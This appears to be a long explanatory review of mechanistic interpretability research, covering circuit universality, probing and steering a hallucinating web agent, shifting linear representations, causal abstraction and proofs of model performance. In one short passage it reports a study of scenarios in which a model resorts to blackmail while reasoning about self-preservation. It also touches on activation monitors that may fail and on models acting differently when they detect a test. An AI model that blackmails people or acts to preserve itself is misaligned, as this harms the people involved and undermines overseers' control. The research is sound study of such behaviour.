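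Stander and colleagues studied the same design and task and concluded that the network works by elimination. In one typical neuron, each of the two shuffles contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined shuffle moves a particular object to a particular place, so the neuron firing rules out that move. When the sum is negative, the neuron doesn't fire, but another neuron with the signs reversed does. Five objects and five places give 25 possible moves, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify the shuffle. Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to understand why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. They write that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in an interpretation.

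Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two sets of observations into a third account and found a stricter way to compare the accounts. If an explanation is good enough, a computer program should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every pair. They trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all 100 answered every pair correctly. The program based on elimination could not guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, but only 0% for about half.

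A guarantee can fail even when the explanation is correct, because the program may make overly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues therefore examined the networks that failed, and found that many did not match their account. They also repeated the causal experiments that Stander and colleagues had used to support the elimination account, this time on a network that account could not fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so those experiments were weak evidence for the elimination account.

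The 100 networks had the same design, task and perfect accuracy, but they did not all fit one detailed explanation. They did all show the basic patterns that both earlier teams had reported in individual neurons. This is roughly what weak universality predicts, and it suggests that researchers should recheck a detailed explanation on each newly trained network, even if only the starting weights differ.

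### What does recur

The best-known recurring part of language models is the *induction head*. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". Many models have attention heads that behave this way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the similarity extends to the circuits inside the heads, which determine which words each head attends to and what it copies.

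An induction head is useful in almost any text that repeats itself, which may be why so many models learn one. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for one in a new model, but this doesn't tell them what the model will use it for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, finds evidence for weak universality but not for strong universality. It bases that judgement on the work of Chughtai and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

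Other researchers try to match features directly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes two methods, Universal Sparse Autoencoders and SPARC, that train one dictionary on several models at once. Each feature in the dictionary gives researchers a common label for something in each model. But the training pushes the models into a common set of features, so the dictionary alone is weak evidence that their features would have matched without it.

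### Does varied training produce readable features?

An agent's training may affect how readable it is. Jucys and colleagues cite Hilton and colleagues (2020) as finding that interpretability methods made for vision networks often fail on agents that learn from images through reinforcement learning. Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis* to explain this. It holds that readable features form only if the training is varied enough, for example if a game-playing agent has practised on many levels. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise what to do at each spot, so it has little need for a general feature such as "enemy".

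VPT shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent's training was varied enough. Every episode in its Minecraft environment starts in a newly generated world, yet VPT attacked a villager it had apparently mistaken for a tree. Its training worlds may have varied in many ways but rarely shown a motionless villager under leaves, in which case the network didn't need to learn to tell the villager from a tree. Studies of robots point to a similar problem. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a robot can complete its tasks without a general understanding of them, and warns against assuming that its features will be clean or carry over to other settings.

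These cases fit the hypothesis but don't test it. A test would need to vary the training levels, keep the rest of the setup the same, and measure how many features people can interpret.

### Adapting methods to other networks

*Vision-language-action models* control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many are built on language models, so researchers have tried to reuse methods developed for those models, but the different kind of output causes difficulties. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* points out that methods like the logit lens depend on a readable output vocabulary. A small change in the angle of a robot's wrist is much harder to interpret than a word or a chess move.

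Early robot projects such as RT-1 showed attention patterns but did not analyse what the network represented internally, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. By 2025 researchers were probing robot models for an internal picture of the world and using SAEs to find steering directions. They had to change both how they applied SAEs and which inputs they compared. Grant and colleagues found that an SAE must process each token separately to preserve the robot's actions. Another team found steering directions by comparing inputs that called for different actions, whereas a chatbot study might have compared polite and rude text.

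Researchers have to adapt their methods differently for networks with other internal designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, they have to decide which experts to count. For the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, they had to follow the plan across ticks. A *state-space model* has no attention heads and carries forward a running summary of its input. To use circuit tracing on one, researchers would have to freeze the factors that control what the summary keeps and discards, instead of an attention pattern.

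Changes like these let researchers apply a method to more networks, but the resulting explanations are less detailed than those possible for a well-understood task. Wu and colleagues could check an idealised version of their network on all 14,400 pairs with a single forward pass, because the multiplication table has an exact symmetry that makes every pair equivalent. Web pages and software projects have no such symmetry. Researchers can train an SAE on activations from almost any network, including one that browses the web, but they get a list of features without the algorithm that connects them. Abstract explanations also cover more networks by leaving out detail. The strategy McCracken and colleagues describe covers clocks, pizzas and several other designs, but someone who wanted to correct a wrong sum in one of those networks would still have to find which neurons to change.

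## Following a decision over many steps and through the environment

Choosing a Sokoban move or adding hours on a clock face takes one short computation, but a language-model agent looking for a used car online may need ten or more actions, and it writes each action token by token. This changes what researchers have to explain.

An agent's context grows as it acts. Suppose the agent loads one 3,000-token web page before each action and keeps every page in its context. The network processes 3,000 tokens before the first action and 30,000 before the tenth. Its attention heads can then draw from ten times as many positions, and the same piece of information, such as the name of a button, may appear in several of them.

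Each action also changes the next input. If the agent clicks "Shop" instead of "Finance", it gets a different page. A researcher who changes one activation at step 1 may therefore change the network's input text at step 2, and so change almost every later activation.

Part of the computation also happens outside the network. A coding agent may write its plan to a file, run tests with another program and hand a subtask to a second agent. When the coding agent opens the file thirty steps later, the network receives the old plan as ordinary input text.

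### What single-step methods assume

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied how standard methods cope with these changes. They argue that the methods depend on assumptions that hold for short, fixed prompts but can fail for agents:

- *Localizability*: a few components and input positions within one step account for the behaviour.
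- *Stationarity*: researchers have a stable baseline run to compare with the run they want to explain.
- *Temporal locality*: the network represents a decision at the step and token where the decision shows up in the output.
- *Matching data*: the inputs used to train a probe, an SAE or a steering direction resemble the inputs the agent receives.

### A web agent that invents buttons

The researchers tested these assumptions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. It carried out tasks on live websites, with at most ten page interactions per task. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three of its previous steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list, including the *selector*, a string that identifies an element on the page. The prompt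 also included an instruction in capital letters not to use any other action.

Of the 2,071 actions the model took in 300 episodes, 32.6% were not on the list, and the researchers counted these as hallucinations. In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

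Many of the other hallucinations followed the same pattern. The logit lens showed words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in layers 21 to 27, often with the Chinese word for "search" appearing first, at layer 24. The model seemed to follow a common way of using websites without adapting it to the page.

### Looking for the responsible parts

To test whether errors could be localized to particular components, Aghzal and colleagues started with steps where the model had chosen a valid action. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten, one layer at a time, and separately added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. Amplifying layer 15 produced invalid actions, but these were broken strings such as "R-1000000000", unlike natural hallucinations such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Disrupting a component can therefore cause errors even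 if that component isn't the source of the agent's natural errors.

The researchers also tried more than 40 combinations of components. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of feed-forward layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. This is good evidence against a simple cause at the level of whole heads and layers. But scaling a component's output is a crude intervention, so a smaller set of neurons or features might still cause the hallucinations.

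The responsible part of the input was also hard to find. The researchers took cases where the model had written "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt. Noise in the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.325, while noise in the task description or at the start of the selector left it at about 0.67 or 0.68. Restoring the original activations for the action list at layer 27 raised the probability by up to 0.36.

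So the list matters, but the experiment doesn't show which of its properties leads the model to invent a search box. In simpler tasks the next step is obvious. If a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", researchers can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and check whether the model answers "Rome", but they can't do this with a long list of links because it has no single word to swap.

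The source of the information also changed from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector before and could copy it from its history when noise had made the list unusable. Someone who looked only at those steps might conclude that the agent doesn't need the list.

### Two runs that stop matching

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs for activation patching by taking a step with a valid action, removing that action from the list of actions and running the model again. The two prompts differed by only one entry, but removing the action did not reliably cause the hallucination needed for the comparison.

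It caused one in only 38% of cases. In the rest, according to an earlier version of the study, the model chose another valid action. At the next step, the two runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, and the overlap between the words on their pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same set of words.

The researchers conclude that the runs were in entirely different parts of the website. That seems too strong given how many words the pages share, although shared menus could explain much of the overlap. Patching is still a problem because activations from two different pages don't line up. Stationarity therefore failed after a single action. Researchers could use the 38% of pairs that worked at the first step, but these may over-represent pages where the agent had no attractive alternative.

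### Predicting the error and correcting it

To test temporal locality, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's next action would be a hallucination. They trained the probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. A probe on layer 18's activations at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

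The probe made this prediction before the model had written any tokens. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had already committed to the wrong action. A more modest explanation is that the model may hallucinate more often on certain kinds of pages, and the probe may simply recognise those pages. In that case, the activations would contain information that predicts the error, but the model might not yet have made the decision.

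Steering gives better evidence because it changes the outcome. The researchers added the probe's direction towards valid actions to the activations, then counted how many hallucinations became valid and how many valid actions became hallucinations. The table compares these results, all at the same steering strength, with those of the best intervention on components.

| Intervention | Format of action list | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
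|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling heads and feed-forward layers | JSON | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | JSON | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | JSON | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the selector's value, layer 18 | JSON | 46.3% | 19.4% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | Markdown | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The best result, 85.4%, comes from steering after the model had already written its thought. Steering before it had written anything fixed at most 41.5%. The lower figure still suggests that something at the end of the prompt influences the error, but it is weaker evidence of an early commitment than 85.4% would be.

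The samples also seem small. Every fix rate for steering with the JSON list matches a whole number of cases out of 41, so 85.4% is probably 35 out of 41.

Whether steering helps overall depends on how often the agent hallucinates. Suppose this model takes 1,000 actions, of which 326 would be hallucinations without steering. At the rates in the table, steering fixes about 278 of them and breaks about 47 of the 674 valid actions, so the error rate drops from 32.6% to about 9.5%. If an agent hallucinated on only 5% of its actions, the same steering would raise the error rate to about 7.4%. An action also counts as fixed if it appears on the list, though it may not help with the task.

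The last row of the table shows how well the direction works when the data no longer match. The researchers kept the same tasks and selectors but changed the action list from JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs, to a numbered markdown list, and the fix rate fell from 85.4% to 58.1%. The direction therefore depends partly on the list's format, which a developer might change in any software update.

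Aghzal and colleagues also applied an SAE with 131,072 features that other researchers had trained on the model. The ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They suspect that SAEs trained on ordinary text miss concepts that matter only to agents, such as keeping track of a goal. Other explanations are possible, because they tested only one SAE at one layer and did not compare it with an SAE trained on agent data.

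The study covers one small model and one type of failure. In earlier work that the researchers cite, even frontier models invented page elements when limited to clicking, scrolling, typing and hovering, but larger models may do so through different mechanisms. The percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for other agents. Matching runs will probably be difficult for other agents too, because the difficulty comes from how the website responds to each action, not from this particular model.

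### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

The steering direction became less effective when the prompt format changed. A direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the answer.

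They measured the separation with

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, true answer) − φ(q_i, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score. The margin is positive if true answers score higher overall. If a true answer scores 2 and a false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3.

The margin became negative after a short exchange in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. Perhaps the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe to separate true from false answers in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

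This sturdier probe failed in longer role-play. The researchers gave the model the text of a conversation about its own consciousness, and another about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

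Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing a lasting belief. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect. The researchers also found that steering in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation.

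A monitor that checks an agent's activations for ones that mean "this is false" could work well on unrelated facts and fail on the subject the agent is working on. SAEs have a similar weakness, because researchers usually assume that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text.

These conversations were few and extreme, and none came from an agent carrying out a task. The probe also read activations after the researchers had supplied an answer, so it doesn't show what caused the model's own answers. The mechanism behind the change is unknown. But the change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version, so there is little reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem.

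### Which steps of written reasoning matter

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can divide this text into units larger than a token and test which ones affect the outcome. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

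They measured the importance of a sentence as follows:

1. Stop the solution just before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Stop it just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. For example, if a problem has only two possible answers and the model answers correctly 70% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, the divergence is about 0.34.

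Measured by resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately. But an earlier plan may have made a calculation almost inevitable, in which case resampling attributes the influence to the plan.

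In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence that made the model check the first digit could change its answer, but not one that only repeated the multiplication.

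Bogdan and colleagues also intervened inside the model, blocking all attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the resampling scores are noisy and the two methods measure somewhat different effects. Even so, the two methods can't yet substitute for each other.

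Resampling also takes a lot of computation, with around 14,400 continuations for a full analysis of an average solution. For a web agent, each continuation could involve a series of requests to a live website, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, though a reader could easily have taken them for the motive. They also found that artificial edits to the reasoning had smaller and less stable effects on decisions than choosing among continuations the model had written itself. They argue that one sample of reasoning is not enough to establish what caused a decision, because the model could have reached the same decision in many other ways.

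### The network and the rest of the system

Even a complete account of the network would leave part of the trajectory unexplained. Under the closed-system assumption, it would explain how the policy chooses each action but not how the website, the tools and other people respond.

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, the earlier version of the web-agent study, Aghzal and colleagues point out that the same computation inside the model can lead to different outcomes, depending on the state of the environment. For example, two agents might click "Buy" with exactly the same activations. One gets the item, while the other finds it sold out and spends the next five steps on error pages. An account of the network can explain both clicks but not why the runs went differently.

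The software around the network also affects what the agent does, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard an explanation of the model alone as limited. Suppose a model gives a harmful command 5% of the time, and a system collects ten independent answers before a second model picks one. The chance that at least one of the ten contains the command is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Whether the system runs the command depends on which answer the second model picks.

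They consider systems of several agents especially difficult, and compare them to flocks of birds and marketplaces, which may have properties that nobody could explain by studying each member separately. If they are right, a model-level account can't cover everything, but it is still needed, because the website's code doesn't explain why the agent clicked "Buy". Researchers can also extend a causal account to files, tools and other models, which they can often record and run again. Live websites and people are much harder to record and rerun.

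### What execution logs can explain

Another approach begins with the agent's trajectory, using an *execution log* of what the agent received, wrote and did at each step. In *failure attribution*, researchers or automated tools search the log for the step that caused a task to fail and, in a system of several agents, for the agent responsible. They can test a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning the task from there.

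A log helps when an error shows up long after it began. For example, a coding agent might misdiagnose a bug at step 4, competently carry out the wrong repair and fail a test at step 31. A researcher who traced a circuit at step 31 would be studying the wrong decision, but the log could direct them to step 4.

It can't explain what inside the network led to the wrong diagnosis. The agent may have written down a reason, but the blackmail experiments show that a stated reason may have little effect on what a model does. In the correction test, one successful rerun may be luck, because agents sample their actions. And if a run contains two mistakes that would each make the task fail, correcting only one will not rescue it.

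Aghzal and colleagues favour combining behavioural analysis with mechanistic work. In their study, a simple comparison with the action list found every hallucination, while the internal analysis added an early warning and a partial way to correct the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also draws on both kinds of work, citing research on probes as well as tools that debug multi-agent systems through interventions.

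### How small errors grow

Even an accurate explanation may fail to predict every action in a long run. Suppose an explanation predicts each action correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts all T steps of a run correctly is 0.99^T, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. To predict a whole 100-step run correctly 90% of the time, it would need to be correct on about 99.9% of individual steps.

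Real errors may not be independent. If all of E's mistakes fall in the same 1% of runs, E gets every step right in the other 99%. An average score per step can't distinguish this case from one where the errors are independent.

So far E has predicted each action from the agent's real history. If E is wrong at step 20, its prediction for step 21 still starts from what the agent actually did. Over 100 steps, E is wrong once on average. But someone may want to use E in place of the agent, for instance to predict how a new task will go before letting the agent attempt it. Each step then depends on E's own earlier predictions. After a wrong prediction at step 20, E may reach a page the agent would never have visited, where nobody has tested E.

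Researchers who train robots to copy experts face the same problem. In *imitation learning*, a learner trains on situations that the expert encountered but then acts in situations that result from its own choices. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

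J is the total expected cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters. When an explanation E stands in for the agent, the agent is the expert and E is the learner. If we count a cost of 1 whenever E acts differently from how the agent would in the same situation, and 0 otherwise, then J(expert) is zero and the expected number of disagreements is at most T²ε.

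The square arises because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a learner that never recovers from an error. Its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.01, it loses an average of 0.53 steps in a run of 10 and 1.97 in a run of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In a run of 100, it loses about 37.

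The bound describes the worst case. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it allows 100 disagreements, one for every step of the run. Ross and colleagues also show that growth is slower if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and a single mistake adds at most u to the later cost. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 3 over the same 100 steps when u = 3. A wrong click that the agent would undo with the back button has a small u, but deleting a file may have a larger one.

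They also propose a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert shows what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. Researchers could test an explanation E in a similar way, by using it to choose the actions and recording what the real agent would have done at each point. They would need an environment where E's mistakes are harmless.

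### Is there a shortcut to predicting an agent?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay online by November 2022, makes the more radical objection that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment is probably *computationally irreducible*. This means no simplified model can predict the system's future state without going through the steps in between.

The essay takes the idea from ecology. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often can't do this for a forest, because local interactions and chance events keep changing what happens next. If agents are like forests, the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do in a known environment is to run it there, even for someone who knows its circuits in detail.

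The argument is an analogy, and the essay claims only that irreducibility is plausible for such systems. The argument also concerns prediction more than explanation. The ecologists quoted in the essay say that people can often explain a complex system's behaviour in hindsight even when they could not have predicted it. A circuit that explains why an agent deleted a file would still help someone trying to prevent another deletion.

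Replies to the essay also point out that people rarely need to predict everything. One reader, Erik, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Nobody can predict its exact moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Another reader, Beth, notes that we make many useful predictions about people from their goals, habits and knowledge. A third objects that the idea of irreducibility treats predictability as a yes-or-no question, when some systems are just harder to predict than others.

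The essay accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions, but expects them to be limited in scope. For example, a gas has a predictable temperature and pressure even though nobody can follow each molecule, and ecologists can estimate the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. The disagreement is mostly about whether looking inside a network can reveal the coarse facts people care about, such as whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

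The web-agent study gives a modest reason to think that a coarse regularity can hold across different environments. The researchers couldn't keep two runs comparable for more than one step, yet a simple probe gave useful warning of a class of errors on widely different websites. It didn't need to predict the next page or the exact words of the invented selector. But the probe worked less well when the action list changed format, so even a coarse regularity may hold only under the conditions in which researchers found it.

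## From explained cases to a claim about all inputs

An explanation that fits every case a researcher has examined may still fail on the next one. To justify a claim about all inputs, the researcher has to find an explanation that could cover them, rule out other explanations that fit the same evidence, and show that the chosen explanation would hold on inputs nobody has tried. Each of these steps is hard even for networks far smaller than those used in agents.

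### Searching for a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. A circuit either includes a head or leaves it out, so there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible sets of heads. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 7 × 10^26 years to try them all.

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A list of 144 names has a vast number of possible orderings, but a computer can alphabetize it almost instantly. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a similarly fast method could exist for finding circuits. They studied networks made only of feed-forward layers and treated single neurons as the parts of a circuit.

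Many versions of the circuit-finding problem have been proved *NP-hard*, which means they are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Examples include finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input, and finding the smallest set whose removal changes that output. A circuit that has to work on all inputs is even harder to find, because checking just one candidate means searching for an input on which it fails. Limiting features such as the network's depth often doesn't help, and many of the problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

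More modest questions are tractable. A researcher can find neurons that fire on one list of inputs and not on another by running the network on both lists. It is also easy to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit for a single input, which is a working circuit with at least one part it can't do without. If a researcher removes parts in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network works and an empty one doesn't. Binary search can find such a removal in about eight tests for 144 heads, and the circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. It may still contain many parts that it doesn't need.

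These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every possible network (unless all the other puzzles in the family also have fast solutions), but the networks that make the search hard may be very different from trained ones. Other NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses one of them in its method for finding the smallest circuit, because modern solvers usually handle it well. Nobody has shown, though, that trained networks are easy cases. Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit without testing 2^144 sets, but they could not show that no smaller circuit would work.

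### Several circuits with perfect scores

Even a complete search may not produce a single answer. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v1 gives x2.
- v2 and v3 both give x1.
- v4 and v5 both give 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 if they are the same.
- v6 always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1, and 0 otherwise. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output always equals x2.

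Six parts make 64 possible circuits, and 16 of them match the network on every input. Five of the 16 have no unnecessary parts. One is v1 alone, and the other four combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. The first implies that the network copies x2, while the other four imply that it checks whether the inputs differ and then uses x1 to work out x2.

A common search method goes through the parts in turn and drops each one the circuit can do without. Here it finds none of the five. It drops v6 and then stops, because removing any other single part changes the output, so it keeps five parts when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it, the method ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. The example doesn't meet this condition, since v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not.

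Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen in trained networks too, with many circuits and many algorithms fitting the same tiny network. Someone who mainly wants to predict and control a network could reply that the choice between two explanations may not matter if both predict the same result for every intervention.

That reply works only if the explanations agree about interventions, and in the six-part network they don't. Someone who took v1 to be the whole mechanism would expect the network to work without v2, but removing v2 makes the output wrong whenever x1 is 1. Someone who settled on v2 and v4 would expect the network to work without v1, but removing v1 makes the output always 0. Each circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, but treating it as the whole mechanism leads to wrong predictions about what the full network depends on.

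### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit lists parts, while an algorithm also specifies what they compute. *Causal abstraction* is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes it as a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing one of these variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

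The usual test is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the activations that represent this variable the values they have on the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

Step 3 is a form of activation patching. The algorithm adds a prediction of what the output should become, and the share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

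For example, suppose a network computes whether two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, are different. It has two neurons, h1 = a + b and h2 = max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs 1 if h1 − 2h2 is above zero. The values of (h1, h2) are (0, 0) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when only one input is 1, and (2, 1) when both are 1. In these three cases h1 − 2h2 is 0, 1 and 0, so the network is correct for every input.

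One algorithm for this task computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs "different" if the first is true and the second is false. We can match the first variable to h1 and the second to h2. Suppose we run both the algorithm and the network on two 1s as the base, but replace the second variable with its value from the source, two 0s. In the algorithm, "both" becomes false, so the output changes to "different". In the network, h2 becomes 0 and h1 − 2h2 becomes 2, so the output is also "different". The other interchanges match too.

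A second algorithm computes in one step whether the inputs differ, then passes the result on. We can match its only variable to h1 − 2h2, and this algorithm also passes every test. By that standard, the same two neurons implement both algorithms.

The test can still rule out an algorithm. A third algorithm checks separately whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1. It fails the test because the network's activations are identical in those two cases, and no swap can change one variable without the other.

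### When every algorithm fits

In larger networks, the variables rarely correspond to particular neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

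Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, the definition rules out almost nothing. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would lead to it. The two-neuron network breaks the first assumption, which is why the third algorithm could fail there.

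The assumptions matter because, if no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It can assign each set of activations whatever values the algorithm would have, and convert swapped values back into activations that lead to the required output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so a perfect score gives no information about how the network computes its outputs.

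The researchers also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a version of the task in which a model must work out whether Mary or John receives the drink. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name belonged to the first person or the second. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The two smallest trained models could not do the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them, though less perfectly. When they restricted the map to linear functions, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

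In a second experiment, a small network had to compare the vectors in each of two pairs and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. Linear maps could locate the results of the two comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had moved on to another step. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. Either the linear maps had missed information in the third layer, or the nonlinear maps had supplied a computation of their own, and we can't tell which from the scores.

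A claim that a network implements an algorithm is meaningful only if it limits how the network can be mapped to the algorithm. The most common limit is to require a linear map, but this isn't always safe. Some features, such as those arranged in a circle, don't fit a single direction, and Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. In those cases, the map may have learned part of the task itself.

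Testing the map on new kinds of input can expose one that has memorised its cases. In the experiments with names, the nonlinear maps did well on new sentences that used familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the researchers used one set of names for training and another for testing. A lookup table would fail in the same way. A map that passes this test may still fail on other kinds of input.

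### From random tests to proofs

Researchers can also test an explanation's claims about what doesn't matter. In *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers replace some of a network's activations with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers and, according to the explanation, one part of the network depends only on the largest one. Researchers can then replace that part's activations on 12, 5, 9, 11 with its activations on 3, 12, 7, 1. If the network's performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

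The result is an average over random replacements, so an explanation can pass even if a few of them would ruin the output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst possible replacements instead. If the network still gives the right answer, this proves that it will be right whatever the unexplained parts do.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. At that ratio, for the input 12, 5, 9, 11, the head gives about 76% of its attention to 12, 22% to 11, 2% to 9 and almost none to 5, so the model outputs 12.

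The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it needs no understanding of the network and soon becomes impossible as the inputs grow. Doubling the range of numbers would make the proof 32 times as long, and each extra input position would multiply the number of cases by 64.

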